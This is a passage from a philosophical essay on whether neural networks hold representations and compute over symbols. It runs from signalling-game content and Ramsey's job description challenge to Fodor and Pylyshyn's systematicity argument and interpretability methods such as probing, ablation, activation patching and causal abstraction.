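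*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) therefore adds a second quantity, functional content. A signal has functional content only if a selection process, such as evolution or learning, keeps the players' rules in place and the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. Its functional content is the state, or mixture of states, in which the response to the signal leaves both players better off than they would be without signalling. The definition weights each state by how likely it is given the signal and by how much the players gain.

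Their main example is a mating game. A female gets a payoff of 2 if she mates with a high-quality male, 0 if she mates with a low-quality one, and 1 if she refuses. Males can perform a display, which reduces low-quality males' payoffs more. In one stable arrangement, every high-quality male displays, some low-quality males do too, and females accept displaying males half the time. A displaying male is equally likely to be of either quality, so the display doesn't rule out either one.

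Without the display, a female does best by refusing everyone, which gets her 1. If she responds to the display by accepting half the time, she averages 1.5 with high-quality males and 0.5 with low-quality ones. This response does better than refusing only if the male is of high quality, so the display's functional content is that he is. When a low-quality male displays, the signal is false. Shea and colleagues count it as deception if the female accepts him and as attempted deception if she refuses.

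The definition has some awkward consequences, as Shea and colleagues admit. In another of their games, the sender has only two signals for three states and uses M1 for both S1 and S2. The receiver's response to M1 earns 7 in S1 and 4 in S2, and the average payoff without signalling is also 4. Since the response beats that average only in S1, the functional content of M1 is S1 alone. M1 would then seem to be false whenever the sender uses it for S2, although the players are doing as well as they can with two signals. If the response earned 4.1 in S2, the content would become "S1 or S2", with S2 contributing about 3% of the weight. This small increase in payoff changes the weights only slightly, but it makes M1 count as true when the sender uses it for S2.

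Functional content also covers only description. It specifies the conditions in which a signal is true, but not whether the signal directs behavior. Researchers can still look for functional content in a trained network, where reductions in error play a role somewhat like payoffs. They can ask in which conditions the later layers' response to a pattern helped reduce the error.

### Ramsey's challenge

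In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey separates the question of what gives a representation its particular content from the question of what makes a state function as a representation at all. He calls answering the second question the job description challenge. An adequate answer has to explain how the state's content matters to the way the system uses it. It also has to classify the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, books and hand signals, as representations without including nearly everything else.

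Ramsey thinks that much of neuroscience fails this challenge because it relies on receptors, which are states that something in the environment reliably activates. He calls them "causal mediators" or "relay switches". The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but nobody concludes that its job is to represent them. If reacting reliably were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that it involves states set off by specific conditions, which Ramsey calls a "remarkably boring thesis". In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) says that the only notion Ramsey accepts as faithful to representationalism is the sort of structured representation that the computational theory of mind assumes.

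The challenge applies to neural networks. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier that is right 99% of the time when it reads b's value from a network's activations. This shows that the activation pattern reliably varies with the value, as a receptor would, but not that the network uses the pattern as a record of the value.

### Triggers

Nearly all of Ramsey's examples are states that are supposed to describe something. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, poses the same challenge for states that shape what a system does. People ordinarily count some of these as representations, including blueprints, assembly instructions and the painted footprints that show travellers where to stand in an airport scanner.

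Ward uses "trigger" for the directive counterpart of a receptor, a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract. This causal explanation is complete without saying that the firing represents the command "contract", although one could describe it that way. Similarly, the heart's contractions send oxygen round the body without representing an instruction to deliver it, an example Ward takes from the philosopher Carolyn Price.

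On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome "in a way that is decouplable from any particular behavior". For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead to different finger and arm movements depending on where the hand starts and what shape the object is, but the result is a grasp each time. Saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey can grasp things when conditions vary. A motor neuron has only one way to make its muscle contract, so its activity does not meet Ward's condition.

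The contribution has to be specific, so that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. The cerebellum helps keep the body upright, which throwing a ball requires, but its balance-keeping states don't represent "throw the ball". Ward requires only that the state could bring about its outcome in other ways, so a state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would have produced a grasp with different fingers after an injury.

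Ward models this on perception. Tyler Burge has argued that perceptual representation depends on constancies, such as seeing an object as the same size when it moves closer. In perception, the internal state stays the same while the stimulation varies. Similarly, with a directive representation, the outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies. On one reading, Price instead looks for variation in the functions that a movement serves on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum moves it towards food at one time and away from danger at another, which alone can't show that anything inside the bacterium represents a goal.

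The hardest objection to Ward's account is that it is unclear what counts as a different behaviour. A motor neuron releases its transmitter at many junctions with the muscle, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If release at each junction or beating at each rate is a separate behaviour, motor neurons and hearts are representing after all. One reply is that the purpose of the explanation determines which differences matter, but then a state represents only relative to a purpose. Another is that two behaviours differ only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward concedes that this second reply might only move the problem or be circular. Burge's constancies face the same problem, since an object seen from a millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus.

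Another objection is that the account implies that many neuroscientists are wrong when they talk of motor commands. Ward accepts this implication, arguing that scientists are often unsure when to call brain activity a representation.

Ward's condition also seems to contradict Lewis and his successors, who hold that a signal is more directive the more tightly it fixes the receiver's response. Ward answers that they assume a signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. A tight connection isn't enough to make a signal a representation, since such connections are common and even the heart has one. Ward adds that the views may agree if the signal fixes a distant outcome but leaves the movements open.

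Even so, the two approaches can classify the same signal in opposite ways. Suppose a bee's dance specifies one of two places, and the bees that follow it have to check the wind before choosing a heading. By Chen's criterion the dance is a report, because it doesn't determine the act. By Ward's it is a directive representation, because it brings bees to the same place by different headings. Chen's game can't be used to choose between these classifications, since its payoffs depend on the acts and don't show whether different acts lead to the same result. Ward's criterion seems better here, because the bees' flights all end in the same place, whereas the acts that follow from the umbrella belief have no common result.

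A pattern in a language model's last layer that only makes the token "5" more likely would be the closest equivalent to a motor neuron. A pattern that led to "5", "five" or "V", depending on what the surrounding text required, would be a much better candidate for a directive representation. Different behaviours are also easier to define in a language model than in an animal, because the model's vocabulary is a fixed list of possible outputs.

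### Do causal mediators explain just as much?

Neuroscientists often describe the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, as representing faces. Pohl and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for claims like this along four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Roughly, a response is sensitive if it changes with the feature in question, specific if it changes with that feature in particular, invariant if it stays the same when other things change, and functional if the brain uses it.

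In 2026 Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer criticised this approach. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Ramsey and Krakauer argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate how much representations help with explanation and prediction, because explanations in terms of causal mediators can do equally well. We would expect damage to the face area to impair face recognition if the area represents faces, but also if faces cause activity there and that activity causes recognition. The argument also applies to experiments that overwrite a neural network's internal states.

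Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, had already answered Ramsey's earlier version of the argument, drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske. An internal state has its immediate effects through its physical properties, just as a singer's words may break a glass whatever they mean. But Dretske argued that the state's content can explain how it came to have those effects. Suppose a state occurs when a cow is present, and sometimes by mistake when a horse is, and that it makes someone fetch a milking stool. The stool is useful only with cows, so learning strengthens the connection between the state and fetching the stool only when a cow is present. The state's link with cows then explains why it leads to fetching a stool instead of a saddle.

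Rupert counts detectors as mental representations if they belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour, help to guide behaviour towards the things they detect, and came to do so through distinctively cognitive processing. One of Rupert's examples of such processing is backpropagation, which is used to train most neural networks and works by tracing errors back through the network. Many patterns in a language model could qualify, if its behaviour counts as intelligent. The patterns behind the first-line shortcut could also qualify, because training produced them and they help the network to output the number they carry. Rupert's conditions may be right for mental representation, but a state can meet them without being a symbol.

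*Construal-based Notion of Natural Representation* proposes that scientists attribute representations to receptors only in systems they regard as organisms. That would keep the notion from applying to everything that reacts reliably, but it would also exclude language models unless people came to regard them as organisms. *The physics of representation* argues instead that the states of artificial networks meet Ramsey's job description. Its reason is that the world contains too many combinations of features for a system to memorise, so any system that behaves adaptively needs internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relationships to its surroundings. Causal mediators also have causal and informational relationships, so the argument depends on the structural ones.

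In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa defends inferring representations from behaviour. In 1948, Edward Tolman explained how rats found their way through mazes by proposing that they have cognitive maps. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells that they took to represent a rat's position and orientation. The inference is reasonable, but it supports cognitive maps only if they explain the rats' behaviour better than a chain of mediators would, and Krakauer and Ramsey would want evidence that they do.

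Rosa Cao gives a more practical reason for keeping the notion. Cao wrote in 2022 that neural representations should connect facts about wiring with the abilities that neuroscientists want to explain. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* quotes this passage and gives the retina as an example. Pressing on a closed eye produces spots of light, because retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. A list of causes would include both, but scientists say that these neurons represent light, since light is what matters for explaining vision. In another passage, which Ward quotes, Cao grants that scientists sometimes use "representation" as mere shorthand for causal intermediaries.

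Krakauer and Ramsey accept that the brain may have representations, but they want a higher standard of evidence, based on how higher-level computations use a state. By that standard, a pattern that varies with b's value and does nothing except determine the output is only a mediator. The case for calling it a representation would be stronger if later steps in the network could also compare that value with c's, add one to it, or assign it to another variable.

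## What computing over symbols requires

An ordinary computer can use a stored value in many different calculations, partly because of how it stores symbols and partly because of how its operations treat them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought needs both this kind of storage and these kinds of operations. Their argument was about the mind, but it is still the usual starting point for deciding what a network must do to count as computing over symbols.

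### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is productive and systematic.
2. This is because mental representations have constituent structure, and mental processes respond to that structure.
3. A neural network either lacks this combination of structure and processing or has it.
4. If the network lacks it, it can't explain thought. If the network has it, it merely implements a symbol system, and the theory of cognition is the theory of that symbol system.

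Thought is productive if there is no fixed limit to the number of thoughts a person could in principle have. Nobody has infinitely many, but Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limits on memory and attention, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had doubted that people have this unlimited capacity, citing sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a nursery-rhyme sentence about "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also has clauses inside clauses and is easy to follow.

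Because connectionists could still reject this idealisation, Fodor and Pylyshyn put more weight on systematicity. Thought is systematic if the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Language is systematic too, which it would not be if people learned it by memorising a phrase book, because they could learn any line without the others.

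### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

This pair is a good test because both sentences contain the same three words. A system that recorded only which words were present would represent them identically, so a system that distinguishes them must also record who loves whom. The two representations must also share parts, because otherwise it would be a mystery why everyone who can form one can form the other.

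Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a connectionist proposal that meets only the first of these demands. A network represents "John loves Mary" by activating three units, for John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. "Mary loves John" activates Mary-as-subject, loves and John-as-object, so the network can tell the sentences apart. But John-as-subject and John-as-object are two different units. They seem related only because researchers put "John" in both labels, which have no effect on how the network runs. A network could easily have one unit and not the other.

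The proposal also fails for longer thoughts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units would help, such as one for John loving Mary, but their number grows quickly. With 100 names and 10 verbs, the network would need 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 of them, whereas a system that can combine names with verbs needs 110 symbols.

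Spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. A transformer's vector has such constituents only if its entries, or some other parts of it, have meanings of their own.

The parts also have to keep roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. The connectionist Paul Smolensky expected a network's representation of coffee to vary with context, so that it would differ between a can with coffee and a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this would undermine simple reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Smolensky thought a family resemblance between the meanings would be enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had described a kind of resemblance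 that would guarantee the conclusion.

Fodor and Pylyshyn require that representations have constituents and that processes respond to those constituents. They imagine a machine that writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule "whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, write P". This one rule covers "A&B" and much longer expressions. In a simple network, the inference from A&B to A would be a link between two nodes, and every other inference of this form would need its own link. Such a network might simplify statements with three or five parts but not those with two or four, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say human reasoning doesn't have gaps like that.

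### Replies to the argument

Some connectionists deny that people are as systematic as the first step requires. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* says that adults learning something new may generalise systematically only 70–90% of the time. In an experiment by the essay's author and colleagues, people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. The essay concludes that people learn with effort to manipulate symbols, largely by writing them down, and that they internalise an approximation.

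The essay treats recent AI mathematics the same way. Google DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in Lean, a formal proof language, and reached the silver-medal standard. A system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later. A general-purpose language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years.

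The group theory result does little to weaken the first step, because that step is about the thoughts people can have and the kinds of inference they can make, and Fodor and Pylyshyn already allow for mistakes caused by limited memory and attention. The 70–90% figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns generalisation itself. The mathematics shows that a network can reason at a very high level without its designers building in a symbol system. It doesn't show whether training produced something like one inside the network, and the essay suggests that networks can learn to approximate such systems.

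Other replies concern the third step. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn assume connectionists do without structured representations. Many connectionists had tried to build them into networks. The best-known method is Smolensky's tensor products, which combine a filler and its role in one array of numbers.

Fodor and Pylyshyn partly anticipated this when they wrote that a theory with structured representations but only associations between them has "the can but not the opener", because association makes no use of the structure. They also thought a theory of the mind has to explain why any mind that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John", and that designing a network to have both states doesn't explain this. In 1988, the only mechanism they knew of that would ensure it was a symbol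 system. Russin and colleagues describe two newer candidates. One is an architecture that favours compositional solutions. The other is metalearning, in which training on many related tasks teaches a network how to learn new ones.

The fourth step matters more to psychology than to interpretability. If a network implements a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that psychologists should study the symbols and leave the network to others. But someone studying how a particular language model works would still have learned that it computes over symbols. A network might also only approximate a symbol system, as McCoy and colleagues think networks do, in which case neither half of the dilemma describes it well.

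### Going from "dog" to "barks"

Shea agrees that structured representations are important, but argues that there is a more basic difference in how systems process their representations.

On his account, a good computational step is faithful to the contents of the representations involved. In the simplest case, if the inputs are true, the output is true or at least likely to be. A step is content-specific if it is faithful "only because of the specific contents represented at input and output". A non-content-specific step treats its inputs the same way whatever they represent, and what makes it the right step does not depend on their particular contents.

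Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without using the premise that dogs bark, is a content-specific inference. It works because of a fact about dogs, so being able to make it doesn't enable a system to conclude anything about a parrot. By contrast, the inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies" still works if robins replace sparrows. A system that can make the inference in this general way can also infer "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat, so Oleg is skittish", even if it has never encountered meerkats before.

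A system can encode the fact that dogs bark as a disposition or as a premise. If it has only a disposition to go from "dog" to "barks", the fact affects just that transition. If it stores "dogs bark" as a premise, it can also use the fact to infer that an animal that never barks is probably not a dog.

The distinction is independent of compositionality, though the two are easy to confuse. Shea describes networks that learn video games by storing each screen along with the reward that followed. To evaluate a new screen, these networks average the stored rewards, weighting each by how similar its screen is to the new one. This calculation is the same whatever the screens show, even though each stored screen may be a list of numbers with no reusable parts. Conversely, the thoughts "x is a whale" and "x is a mammal" have reusable parts, but going from the first to the second works only because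 of what whales are.

Non-content-specific computation doesn't require variables either. The inference about Abe uses representations of sparrows, flying and a particular bird. Shea contrasts it with a piece of algebra:

$$(x-1)^2 = x^2-2x+1,\quad\text{so}\quad 2x = x^2+1-(x-1)^2$$

Here x is a variable because its content is still to be specified. Both inferences work the same way for other contents, but only the algebra uses a variable. Shea regards variables as an especially flexible way of doing non-content-specific computation.

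Role-filler independence is closer to Shea's idea. A system has it if it can reason about a relation no matter which items stand in that relation. Shea's example is a Romanov family tree made of portraits. The lines mean "parent of", and anyone's portrait could go at either end, even though each portrait shows a particular person. So roles can be independent of their fillers without variables. Shea's category is wider still, because it includes the video-game system, which compares screens in a uniform way without giving them roles like "parent" and "child".

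### Which steps in a network are content-specific?

Whether a network's computation counts as non-content-specific depends on the level of description. At a low level, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix in the same way, whatever the input represents. If that were enough, every network would qualify. Shea is interested in what the trained matrix does to whole patterns of activation, given what those patterns represent.

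At that level, he judged in 2021, the steps from one layer to the next in a trained network are typically content-specific. He cites a 2015 analysis by Güçlü and van Gerven of an image-classifying network, in which successive layers responded to contrasts and edges, then shapes and textures, then parts of objects. This suggests that the network maps particular arrangements of edges to particular shapes, which is more like a collection of "dog, so barks" steps than a general rule. Training encourages this, since learning which images show trains gives the network almost no information about which ones show cherries.

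Shea stressed that this was an empirical question on which there was little research, and named transformers as a possible exception. Some of their components seemed to specialise in relatively general operations, such as attending to whatever word is the object of a sentence, or tracking which expressions refer to the same thing.

As the word "relatively" suggests, the distinction can be hard to apply. A network that correctly copies all ten digits may have learned one way of copying them all or ten separate dispositions, one for each digit, and its outputs are the same either way. A better test is to give it a symbol it never had to copy in training.

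### Why memory matters

Even a completely general operation needs its inputs to be available when it runs. Gallistel gives the example of dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding each new movement to the sum of its earlier ones. Something in the brain has to hold that sum unchanged between movements. If the sum shrank over time, the brain would represent the animal as getting closer to home while the animal sat still.

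Gallistel and King turned this need into a general argument against relying on input-output dispositions alone. In Shea's version, an animal should turn left at a lone pine today because it saw nearly ripe fruit somewhere else a few days ago. If it has no memory separate from its processor, seeing the fruit must have changed the processor so that the animal now reacts differently to the pine. But the animal has seen many other things, any of which could matter later. It therefore needs a suitable disposition for each history it might have had.

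If there are $k$ possible inputs at each of $n$ steps, there are $k^n$ possible histories. With two possible inputs and 30 steps, that is $2^{30}$, or slightly more than a billion, and each further step doubles the number. A system with a read/write memory can store the inputs and look them up later. Storing 30 binary inputs takes 30 bits, and each further step adds one bit.

Those 30 bits can be in over a billion different states, but the system doesn't need separate machinery for each one because it can read any bit the same way, whatever the others are. The saving therefore comes from combining the memory with operations that don't depend on its contents.

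Gallistel and King also point out that a system can break a function of many arguments into a series of functions of two arguments. To add 3, 4, 2 and 6, it can add 3 and 4 to get 7, then add 2 to get 9, then add 6 to get 15, using the same adder each time. It can't break addition down further into functions of one argument, because addition needs two numbers at once. So something has to hold the 7 until the adder combines it with the 2.

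The number of dispositions doesn't always grow exponentially. A system that only reports whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states, however long the sequence is. The argument applies when later behaviour might depend on any part of the history, as it does when the system may have to report the value of any of a program's variables at the end.

### Objections to the memory argument

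Gallistel and King make the argument more formally, based on the limits of machines with finitely many states. Shea accepts that a powerful computer must in some sense write information to memory and read it back, but says the theory leaves open whether an ordinary trained network already does this in some way.

Gallistel and King also offer a practical argument, that every useful computer they surveyed separates memory from processing. Shea doesn't think this is decisive either. After training on many related problems, some networks can learn a new one through changes in activity alone, while their weights stay fixed. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could similarly pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Shea concludes that dispositions can do more than Gallistel and King supposed, though he expects the resources required to keep growing with the number of possible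 sequences. A separate memory also takes more work to search as it fills. In the video-game system, for example, each stored screen adds one more to search through.

The Brains blog post *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of Gallistel and King's book, agrees that many cognitive functions need a read/write memory but disputes that neural networks cannot provide one. It notes that Gallistel and King themselves mention two ways neurons could do so, through activity that keeps circulating or through the strengths of connections. The review adds that digital computers are a very specialised kind of neural network and can bind variables without difficulty.

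Transformers complicate the argument. A trained transformer has fixed weights, but it keeps a vector for every position in the text, and attention can read from the earlier ones. Its store of vectors therefore grows with the input, without new machinery for each possible text. Whether a particular model uses this store as a read/write memory depends on what it has learned to store there and how it retrieves it.

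### Four requirements

The arguments of Fodor and Pylyshyn, Shea, and Gallistel and King suggest four requirements for computing over symbols:

1. Recurring constituents. The system's representations have parts that occur in other representations with the same meaning. A network with unrelated states for John-as-subject and John-as-object doesn't meet this requirement.
2. Temporary binding. The system can attach a filler to a role for as long as it needs to, and then use the role to retrieve the filler. In the four-line program, b has the value 5 only because of the lines above, so a lasting association between b and 5 in the weights would not count.
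3. Operations indifferent to content. The system copies, compares or combines items in the same way whatever they stand for, including items that were not in its training data.
4. Reuse of intermediate results. The system works out part of an answer and uses it as an input to further steps. Given "print b + 1", it would find b's value and then add one, instead of going directly from the whole program to the output.

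A system may meet some of these requirements and not others. The video-game system compares all screens in the same way, although the screens it stores may have no recurring constituents. A network that classifies images can use the same early result, such as the location of an edge, to recognise many objects, even if every step is content-specific. The first-line shortcut that Wu and colleagues found might copy any digit equally well, but it never binds the digit to a variable.

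## How interventions test what a network computes

All four requirements concern what happens inside a network. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, point out that a network's success at a task shows that it has internalised a rule only if it would have failed without that rule. Researchers read, delete and swap internal states to get evidence beyond the network's answers.

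### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal states. To look for b's value in the four-line program, the researcher runs the network on many such programs, saves the vector at the end of each program's third line, and labels it with the correct value of b. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the vector, without changing the network, and tests the probe on programs left out of its training.

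Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, relates a probe's success to the amount of information in the states:

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a property Z, such as b's value, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty left once the vector h is known. A probe's expected loss in bits can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If all ten digits are equally likely, $H(Z)$ is 3.32 bits, so a probe with an average loss of 0.12 bits on new programs indicates that the vectors carry at least 3.2 bits about b's value. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might succeed.

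The network may never use the information that a probe decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

A powerful probe can also compute a value that the network has not computed. Suppose the vector at the end of the third line contains the name a and traces of the first two lines. A large probe could learn to look up a's value itself. Its success would show only that b's value can be worked out from the vector, as it can from the text of the program. Researchers therefore often use only linear probes, or control for how much a probe can memorise.

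Attention weights have a similar limitation. If a head at "print b" puts most of its weight on the third line, it is copying something from there, but the weight doesn't show what the head copies or whether later layers need it.

### Removing a state or part of one

Ablation tests whether a state matters. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or an average, or deletes one direction from a vector, and lets the network finish its run. If accuracy falls, the network depended on what the researcher removed.

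If deleting a component makes a network's answer wrong, the answer may have depended on that component for many reasons. For example, deleting an attention head that keeps track of line breaks could ruin the answer to "print b" even if the head has nothing to do with b. If the answer stays correct, the network may still have been using the deleted component, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

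Harding wants a more selective ablation that removes information about one property and leaves everything else alone. In her example, BERT, an early language model from Google, has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". One vector may carry information about both which nouns are plural and the sentence's grammatical structure. If an intervention aimed at plurality also damages the information about structure, a wrong verb is little evidence of how the model uses either.

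Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode plurality, so it is unclear what counts as removing it. Harding therefore requires that the intervention make every plausible probe less certain about plurality. She suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both conditions as provisional.

### Swapping states between two runs

Even a perfect ablation wouldn't show whether b's state holds the number 5 or a link to a. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, can separate these possibilities. It needs two runs:

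```
Base run        Source run
a = 5           a = 5
c = 7           c = 9
b = a           b = c
print b         print b
```

Without intervention, the network outputs 5 in the base run and 9 in the source run. The researcher saves the state thought to hold b's binding in the source run. She then repeats the base run, replaces the corresponding state with the saved one, and lets the later layers run as usual.

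| What the state holds | Output of the base run after the swap |
|---|---|
| A pointer: b has whatever value c has | 7 |
| A copied value: b is 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 5 |

If the state is a pointer, the later layers follow it to c, which is 7 in the base program. If the state is a copied value, that value is 9. The value of c has to differ between the two runs because, if c were 7 in both, a pointer and a copied value would lead to the same result.

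An output of 5 is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because the first-line shortcut also gives 5 for the base program. The swapped state might hold a binding that the network needs for other programs but not for this one. Adding "d = 3" at the top of both programs would help, because the shortcut would then give 3.

The location of the swap also matters. Before the first layer, the vector at the last word of the third line contains little more than the word itself. Swapping it amounts to retyping the line as "b = c", and any network that can run the program will then print 7. After the last layer, the vector at the final position alone determines the output, so swapping it will always give 9. Neither result shows how the network binds variables. The informative swaps are in between, and researchers usually repeat the experiment at each layer and position.

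### Harding's criteria for a representation

These methods bear on when an internal state represents something, a question raised earlier in discussing Ramsey's causal mediators. Information alone can't settle this question because a state usually correlates with many things besides the one it represents, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a complete definition.

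A successful probe shows that a state carries information about a property. Selective ablation tests whether the system uses that information, since removing it should then make the output worse. To test whether a state can misrepresent the input, Harding defines an intervention called "correct", which changes the state so that later layers process the input as having the property it really has. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the state from verb to noun fixes the classification, the original state misrepresented the word, which explains the mistake.

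The third criterion is controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure on their own. It also argues that making representation relative to a task is acceptable for particular applications but not for a general theory.

In the later paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise a further difficulty. Suppose a network compares pairs of shapes and gets one particular pair wrong. We could say that it computes sameness and misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly computes a slightly odd property that matches sameness except for that pair. The second description fits the network's behaviour better, so the network has made an error only if we have some reason to prefer the first. The paper suggests that the first might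 be preferable because it is simpler, or because the larger system tends to treat the wrong answer as a mistake and correct it.

### Comparing a network with a whole program

Harding's criteria apply to one state at a time, but computing over symbols involves several states working together. Causal abstraction therefore compares the network with a whole proposed program.

The pointer hypothesis and the copied-value hypothesis can each be written as a small program. In the pointer program, the third line stores a name under b, and "print b" looks up that name's value. In the copied-value program, the third line looks up the value and stores it under b, and "print b" prints it. The two programs give the same output for every input, so telling them apart requires changing what is stored under b.

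To compare a program with a network, a researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns a part of the network to each variable in the program and specifies which states of that part correspond to which values. Geiger and colleagues then require that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i in the chosen set. L is the network and H is the program. $L_i$ is the network after the intervention, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the program, and $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the program. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the program and running it. In the swap above, the pointer program predicts 7 and the copied-value program predicts 9, so under an alignment that assigns this state to b, at most one of them can be right.

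*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that this equation doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable to have its own part of the network, with no overlap between parts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task psychologists use to test abstract thinking in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. A natural program checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. In a small network built by hand, two units respond to the first pair. One computes $x_1-x_2$ and the other $x_2-x_1$, with negative results set to zero. Both units are at zero when the objects are the same, and exactly one is active when they differ. The two units together can therefore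 be assigned to the variable that holds the program's result for the first pair.

### Learning the alignment

Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. When Geiger and others trained a network on the task, they couldn't find groups of units that matched the program's variables. They found a match after rotating the space of activations.

A small example shows why rotation helps. Suppose a network stores b's binding in the sum of two units and something unrelated in their difference. In the base run the units are at 4 and 2, so the sum is 6 and the difference is 2. In the source run both are at 5, so the sum is 10 and the difference is 0. Copying only the first unit from the source gives 5 and 2, with a sum of 7 and a difference of 3, which matches neither run. The correct swap changes the base run's sum to 10 and keeps its difference at 2, which puts the units at 6 and 4. A 45-degree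 rotation makes the sum and the difference separate coordinates, apart from a change of scale, so the researcher can swap one without changing the other.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and how many coordinates to assign to each variable. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates the states from both runs, swaps the assigned coordinates, rotates back, and lets the base run continue. It then compares the output with the one the program predicts for the same swap and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the error. Finally, the researcher tries new pairs of inputs and measures how often the network's output matches the program's prediction, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

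The full definition requires agreement under every matching intervention. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and use only states that an actual input would produce.

### Swaps that use a pathway the network doesn't

Swapping part of a network's internal state can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally produce its output that way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap may work by activating a dormant pathway.

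An intervention can produce the output that the pointer hypothesis predicts even if the network never uses the altered coordinates to follow a pointer. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −1 when b points to a and +1 when b points to c, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every ordinary program, though the network would print c's value if it were positive. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). If the researcher replaces only the base state's component along the direction (1, 1) with the source state's, the base state becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the network prints 7, as the pointer hypothesis predicts.

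In this example, swapping the whole state exposes the problem, because the result is (1, 0) and the output stays at 5. Makelov and colleagues conclude that it takes further evidence to show that the network actually uses the chosen part, not that swapping parts of states is useless.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024 that a swap isn't necessarily misleading just because it involves a direction that later layers ignore. Later layers may use only part of the direction in which a network stores something, and a faithful swap will then include the part they ignore. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the example above, where the problem is that the swap connects two coordinates that are unrelated in normal operation.

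### The non-linear representation dilemma

Causal abstraction does not require alignments to be as simple as rotations, and a network might store a variable in a nonlinear way that no rotation could isolate. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing arbitrarily complex alignments makes the test trivial, because any program for a task then matches any network that solves it.

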